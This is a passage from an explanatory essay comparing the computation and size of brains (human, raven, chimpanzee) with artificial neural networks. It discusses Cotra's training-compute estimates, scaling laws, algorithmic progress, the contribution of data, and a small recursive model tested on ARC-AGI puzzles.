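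The lifetime figure is probably too low for a network that starts from nothing, and the evolutionary figure is probably much too high. Most of the computation during evolution went into finding food and avoiding predators, not testing better brain designs, and engineers can change a design deliberately instead of waiting for a useful mutation. But the two figures differ by a factor of about 10^17, so knowing that the answer lies between them doesn't help much.

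Cotra therefore gave most weight to estimates based on how artificial networks learn. She started with a network that takes somewhat more computation to run than a brain, then estimated how much training it would need:

training compute = FLOP/s to run the network × seconds per example × number of examples

The computation needed to run a network is, by itself, a poor guide to the computation needed to train it. Suppose, for illustration, that a network needs 10^16 FLOP/s to run and 10^14 examples to learn from. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10^30 FLOP. If the network has to work for 12 days before getting feedback on whether it succeeded, as it might when learning to manage a project, each example lasts about a million seconds and training takes 10^36 FLOP.

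The distinction limits what we can learn from animals. A raven's brain is evidence about how much computation it takes to run a system with a raven's abilities. If a raven takes three years to grow up, its brain performs between 2 × 10^21 and 7 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, depending on which of the two neuron counts we use. OpenAI used thousands of times more to train GPT-4. But a raven's total, like a person's, leaves out what evolution contributed.

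Ravens give even less reason to lower the evolutionary figure. Their ancestors and ours have been evolving for the same length of time, and were the same animals for about half the history of nervous systems. Large numbers of forebrain neurons evolved separately in birds and primates, which suggests that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce ape-like abilities. But human abilities have appeared in only one lineage, so we can't tell from this whether they needed such luck.

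### Whether a raven lowers the estimate for general intelligence

The human brain is still the only working example of a general intelligence, and the estimate for running one is about 10^15 FLOP/s. A raven's brain is estimated at less than a tenth of that, 10^13 to 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is enough for what ravens do. The estimate for general intelligence would fall to the raven's level if ravens could do everything people can, but no bird has learned a full human language, written a proof or built on centuries of recorded knowledge.

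Ravens could lower the estimate by showing that a brain can do the same work as a primate's with fewer neurons. Suppose they matched chimpanzees in every ability, with a sixth as many neurons in the pallium as a chimpanzee has in its cortex. If a human mind could run equally well on a bird-like design, dividing by six would lower the estimate from 10^15 to about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. A chimpanzee's brain weighs 29 times as much as a raven's, so scaling by brain mass instead would lower the estimate to about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

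The evidence doesn't support going that far. Ravens have matched chimpanzees on only some tests, and nobody knows whether the bird design would still be as efficient in a brain with human abilities. Paul Christiano also told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, no design could be much more efficient at those tasks.

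Even the sixfold reduction would be small compared with the uncertainty in the human estimate. Someone who thinks a human brain needs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would have reason to lower both ends by less than a factor of ten if ravens matched chimpanzees in everything. Learning how much computation a single neuron does could change the estimate far more.

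## Size and method in artificial networks

Researchers routinely do an experiment with artificial networks that nobody can do with brains. They keep the design, the source of the training data and the training procedure the same, change the number of parameters, and compare how well the networks perform. They can also change the method while holding the computation fixed.

### One design at different sizes

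A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as networks of one design get more parameters and more data:

L = E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the constants a, b, α and β to their results. E is the loss that would remain however large the network grew, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

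Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, fitted a law of this kind, without E, to six language models of one design, ranging from 5 million to 828 million parameters. To link loss to test scores, they used other models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the link also held for two models with tens of billions.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If developers divide this computation, C, sensibly between parameters and data, the law becomes:

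L = E + cC^(−γ)

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used an E of 1.9 and measured a γ of 0.093 for small Transformers, the design behind most current language models. If such a model has a loss of 3.9, then 2.0 of it is reducible. Ten times as much computation multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, and the loss falls to 3.5. Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much computation. This lowers the loss from 3.9 to 2.9 and raises the typical probability the model gives to the correct token from 2.0 to 5.5 percent.

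The gains are predictable but require a lot of computation, and the amount depends heavily on the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues, using different data and a different way of dividing text into tokens, had found an exponent of 0.154. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes only 90 times as much computation.

Developers have changed their minds about how to divide computation between larger networks and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow equally, so a hundredfold increase in computation should go to ten times as much of each. But this rule minimises only the computation used in training, and a smaller network needs less computation to run. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September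 2026, developers now train leading models for up to 100 times longer than the rule recommends for their size.

A lower loss matters only if it makes a model more capable. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used a single recipe, and fitted this line:

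capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much training compute adds 0.39 units, over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 fits this pattern. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5's initial training as for GPT-4's, and that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as a trend from eight Llama 3 models predicted. It gained 0.49 units on Ho and colleagues' scale.

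### Models of different design and date

GPT-5 broke the pattern by scoring 0.56 units more than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that its final training run very likely used less computation. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and includes practice at reasoning through problems. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training methods could replace nine-tenths of the computation in the earlier stage. In its example, a model that took $200 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of initial training and $2 million of post-training.

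These figures leave out the experiments needed to develop the methods, and OpenAI probably used more computation on GPT-5 in total. Epoch AI also expected the reduction to be temporary, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of the computation.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, shows how much method can matter. It scored 0.91 units higher than GPT-4, though Epoch AI estimates that it used less than three times as much training compute. At the average slope for Llama models, that much extra compute would add at most 0.18 units. To reach o3's score by enlarging GPT-4 alone, OpenAI would have needed about 225 times as much training compute, with a range of 95 to 2,000 times depending on which Llama family's slope is used. But o3 also does more computation while answering a question, so its training compute understates the computation its ability requires.

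Parameter counts are an even less reliable guide. Xiao and colleagues defined a model's effective size as the number of parameters their own reference design would need to match its test scores. They divided this by the model's actual size to get its capability density. A 4-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while two small models from 2024 reached about 3. A model with 2 billion parameters and a density of 3 would match one with 60 billion and a density of 0.1. The rise in density helps explain why abilities that first appear in the most advanced models are likely to reach models that run on a personal computer within a year, as Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates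 of 2025* reports.

Density overstates the progress in method because it is based on the number of parameters and doesn't account for how long developers trained them. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Much of the gain therefore came from using more computation to train each parameter. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

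Algorithmic efficiency is a better measure of method because it counts training computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Most of the uncertainty is about how much capability a model of fixed design gains from more computation. If it gains little, better methods must explain more of the progress. The slope from Llama 3.1 implies that efficiency rose twentyfold a year, while the slopes from the two older model families imply fourfold and fivefold.

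Other estimates don't narrow this down much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects figures from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and its author's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that two well-known figures of three or four times a year concern the cost of training a model, while a third concerns the cost of running one. It attributes most of the savings in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small network to imitate a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small network kept 97 percent of the larger one's abilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger network.

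Across all the models that Ho and colleagues studied, capability still rises with training compute. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Comparisons between species have the same problem. Comparisons within families of Llama models avoid it, but there are only three families, with four models each.

### Better data and better memory

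Better training data account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public data sets from the same years, and trained networks for each combination with up to 10^19 FLOP. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had the same effect as using 12 times more computation, compared with 3.7 times more for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 one.

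Careful data selection probably helps very small networks like these most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. The test also consisted mostly of easy multiple-choice questions, and Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that measured progress depends on what researchers test. Developers filled the training data of Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, with mathematics, code and practice questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, and would probably know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008.

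Size is still a good predictor of scores on tests of factual memory, even across models of different designs. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual recall of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The logarithm of the number of parameters explained about 82 percent of the variation in scores, and models with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. If recall per parameter had improved as fast as reasoning seems to have, scores at a given size would have risen by about 15 points a year.

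This result makes sense if a network needs a certain amount of storage for each unrelated fact but can learn to reason more efficiently. It also means that capability per parameter depends on the ability being measured. A small modern model may solve problems that a much larger, older one could not, yet know fewer facts.

### Methods that need scale

Some methods look unimpressive in small networks but become much better in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a Transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

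The gap grows because the two designs have different exponents. With γ at 0.093, a Transformer must increase its computation about 27-fold to lower the reducible loss from 3.4 to 2.5. The widening gap implies that an LSTM must increase its own about 100-fold for the same improvement. A researcher who tested only tiny networks would see a modest advantage for the Transformer and could miss how quickly it grows.

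Most other changes had small effects that did not depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made since 2017 and found that the exponent hardly changed. The improvements also overlapped. If their separate gains and the gain from replacing LSTMs had multiplied together, a small modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was only 7.9.

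Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had earlier estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small networks. At the scale of 2023 models, they estimate a gain of about 3,360-fold, including a factor of 352 from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a factor of 3.7 from a better balance of parameters and data.

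The larger figure is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 estimate is for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, over 100,000 times more. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the result, and better tuning might have improved the LSTMs. The experiments are good evidence that the gap widens over the range tested, but much weaker evidence for its size in a modern model.

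If the finding is right, developers need more computation to benefit from better methods, so the two are not separate sources of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work well at large scale because they expected computation to keep growing. With less growth, they might have looked harder for methods that suit small networks. We can't tell from the past record how successful that search would have been.

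### Seven million parameters

One such search produced the Tiny Recursive Model, a puzzle-solving network with only 7 million parameters (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025, *Less is More*). Its hardest test was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and difficult for machines. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

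The model makes a first guess and improves it up to 16 times. In each round, it repeatedly updates a set of working notes from the puzzle, its current answer and its earlier notes, and then revises the answer. The network has only two layers but uses them 21 times per round, which is equivalent to 42 layers in each round and 672 over 16 rounds. It has very few parameters but does far more computation with each one than an ordinary network does.

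| Network | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Earlier recursive model | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on the puzzles | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not public | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau's network beat DeepSeek R1, a language model with almost 100,000 times as many parameters. But Grok 4 did better on both sets of puzzles in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison, and a custom system based on Grok 4 reached 79.6 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the easier set, and 29.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report of a competition based on these puzzles, lists Jolicoeur-Martineau's work as the winner of the first prize for papers.

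The comparison favours the small network because Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it only on puzzles of this kind, with 1,000 altered copies of each. It can only fill in a grid, while DeepSeek R1 can also write programs and answer questions about history. The best design varied between puzzles. A version without attention, the mechanism Transformers use to relate different parts of their input, solved 87.4 percent of very hard Sudokus but none of the mazes.

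Increasing the network from two layers to four, with less repetition to keep the computation about equal, lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4 to 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau thinks the larger network memorised its 1,000 training puzzles instead of learning general rules. More parameters therefore help reliably only when there are enough data to train them.

The Tiny Recursive Model and the four-neuron circuit that can do a bee's counting are both good evidence that a very small network can pass a particular test, but they don't show that a very small network can have general intelligence.

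### How far the comparison with brains holds

Size strongly affects ability among artificial networks of one design, as brain size seems to among primates. It is a much poorer guide to ability when designs differ. A small recent model can outperform a large old one, much as a raven's brain can outperform a far heavier one.

The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs also has a parallel in the scaling rules for primate and rodent brains. A primate brain gains more neurons than a rodent brain from the same increase in mass, so the benefit of its design grows with size. The parallel is only partial because the rules for brains predict the number of neurons, while those for networks predict performance.

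Artificial networks also help explain how size can have a strong effect within a design yet correlate weakly with IQ among people. Researchers compare networks that differ a hundredfold in size, while the standard deviation of human brain volume is about 9.5 percent. A network with 9.5 percent more parameters and 9.5 percent more data would use 20 percent more training compute. At the average slope for Llama models, it would gain 0.03 units, or 3 percent of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Small differences in training could easily hide a gain that small.

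But we can't apply the slope from networks to brains. A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, but it isn't much like either. It is a single number that the network applies in a fixed way, whereas a synapse's effect changes from one millisecond to the next, and it carries a signal only when a neuron fires. The Tiny Recursive Model shows that a parameter count doesn't even determine how much computation a network does.

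Measures such as effective size also have a weakness that neuron counts don't. Researchers calculate a model's effective size from its test scores, so it is bound to agree with those scores. Researchers can count a crow's neurons without knowing anything about its behaviour, so the count could turn out to predict that behaviour badly.

Training data differ too. The models in one Llama family learned from the same collection of text, but no two animals have the same experiences, and those of a crow and a chimpanzee are quite different. Some apparent differences in design between species may therefore be differences in what they had the chance to learn. Better data may also explain most of the recent progress in machines. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that networks have become much better at learning from a given amount of data, and suggests that developers have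 mainly given them a wider and better selection of it.

An animal also begins with inherited structure. Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, put the human genome at 3.2 billion base pairs and the brain at about 100 trillion synapses. A base pair can store two bits, so the genome has less than one bit for every 15,000 synapses. It can pass on rules for growing a brain but not the contents of a trained one. A developer can copy every parameter of a trained network exactly, or distil the network into a smaller one.

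Finally, a larger brain adds mass and uses more energy, so large brains should be most common in animals that gain most from them. A comparison between species therefore mixes the effect of size with the reasons it evolved. In a scaling experiment, the researcher chooses the size of each network, whether or not its performance would justify the expense of running it. Commercial developers face a constraint more like the one on animals because they pay for every answer a model gives, which is one reason they now train small models for so long.
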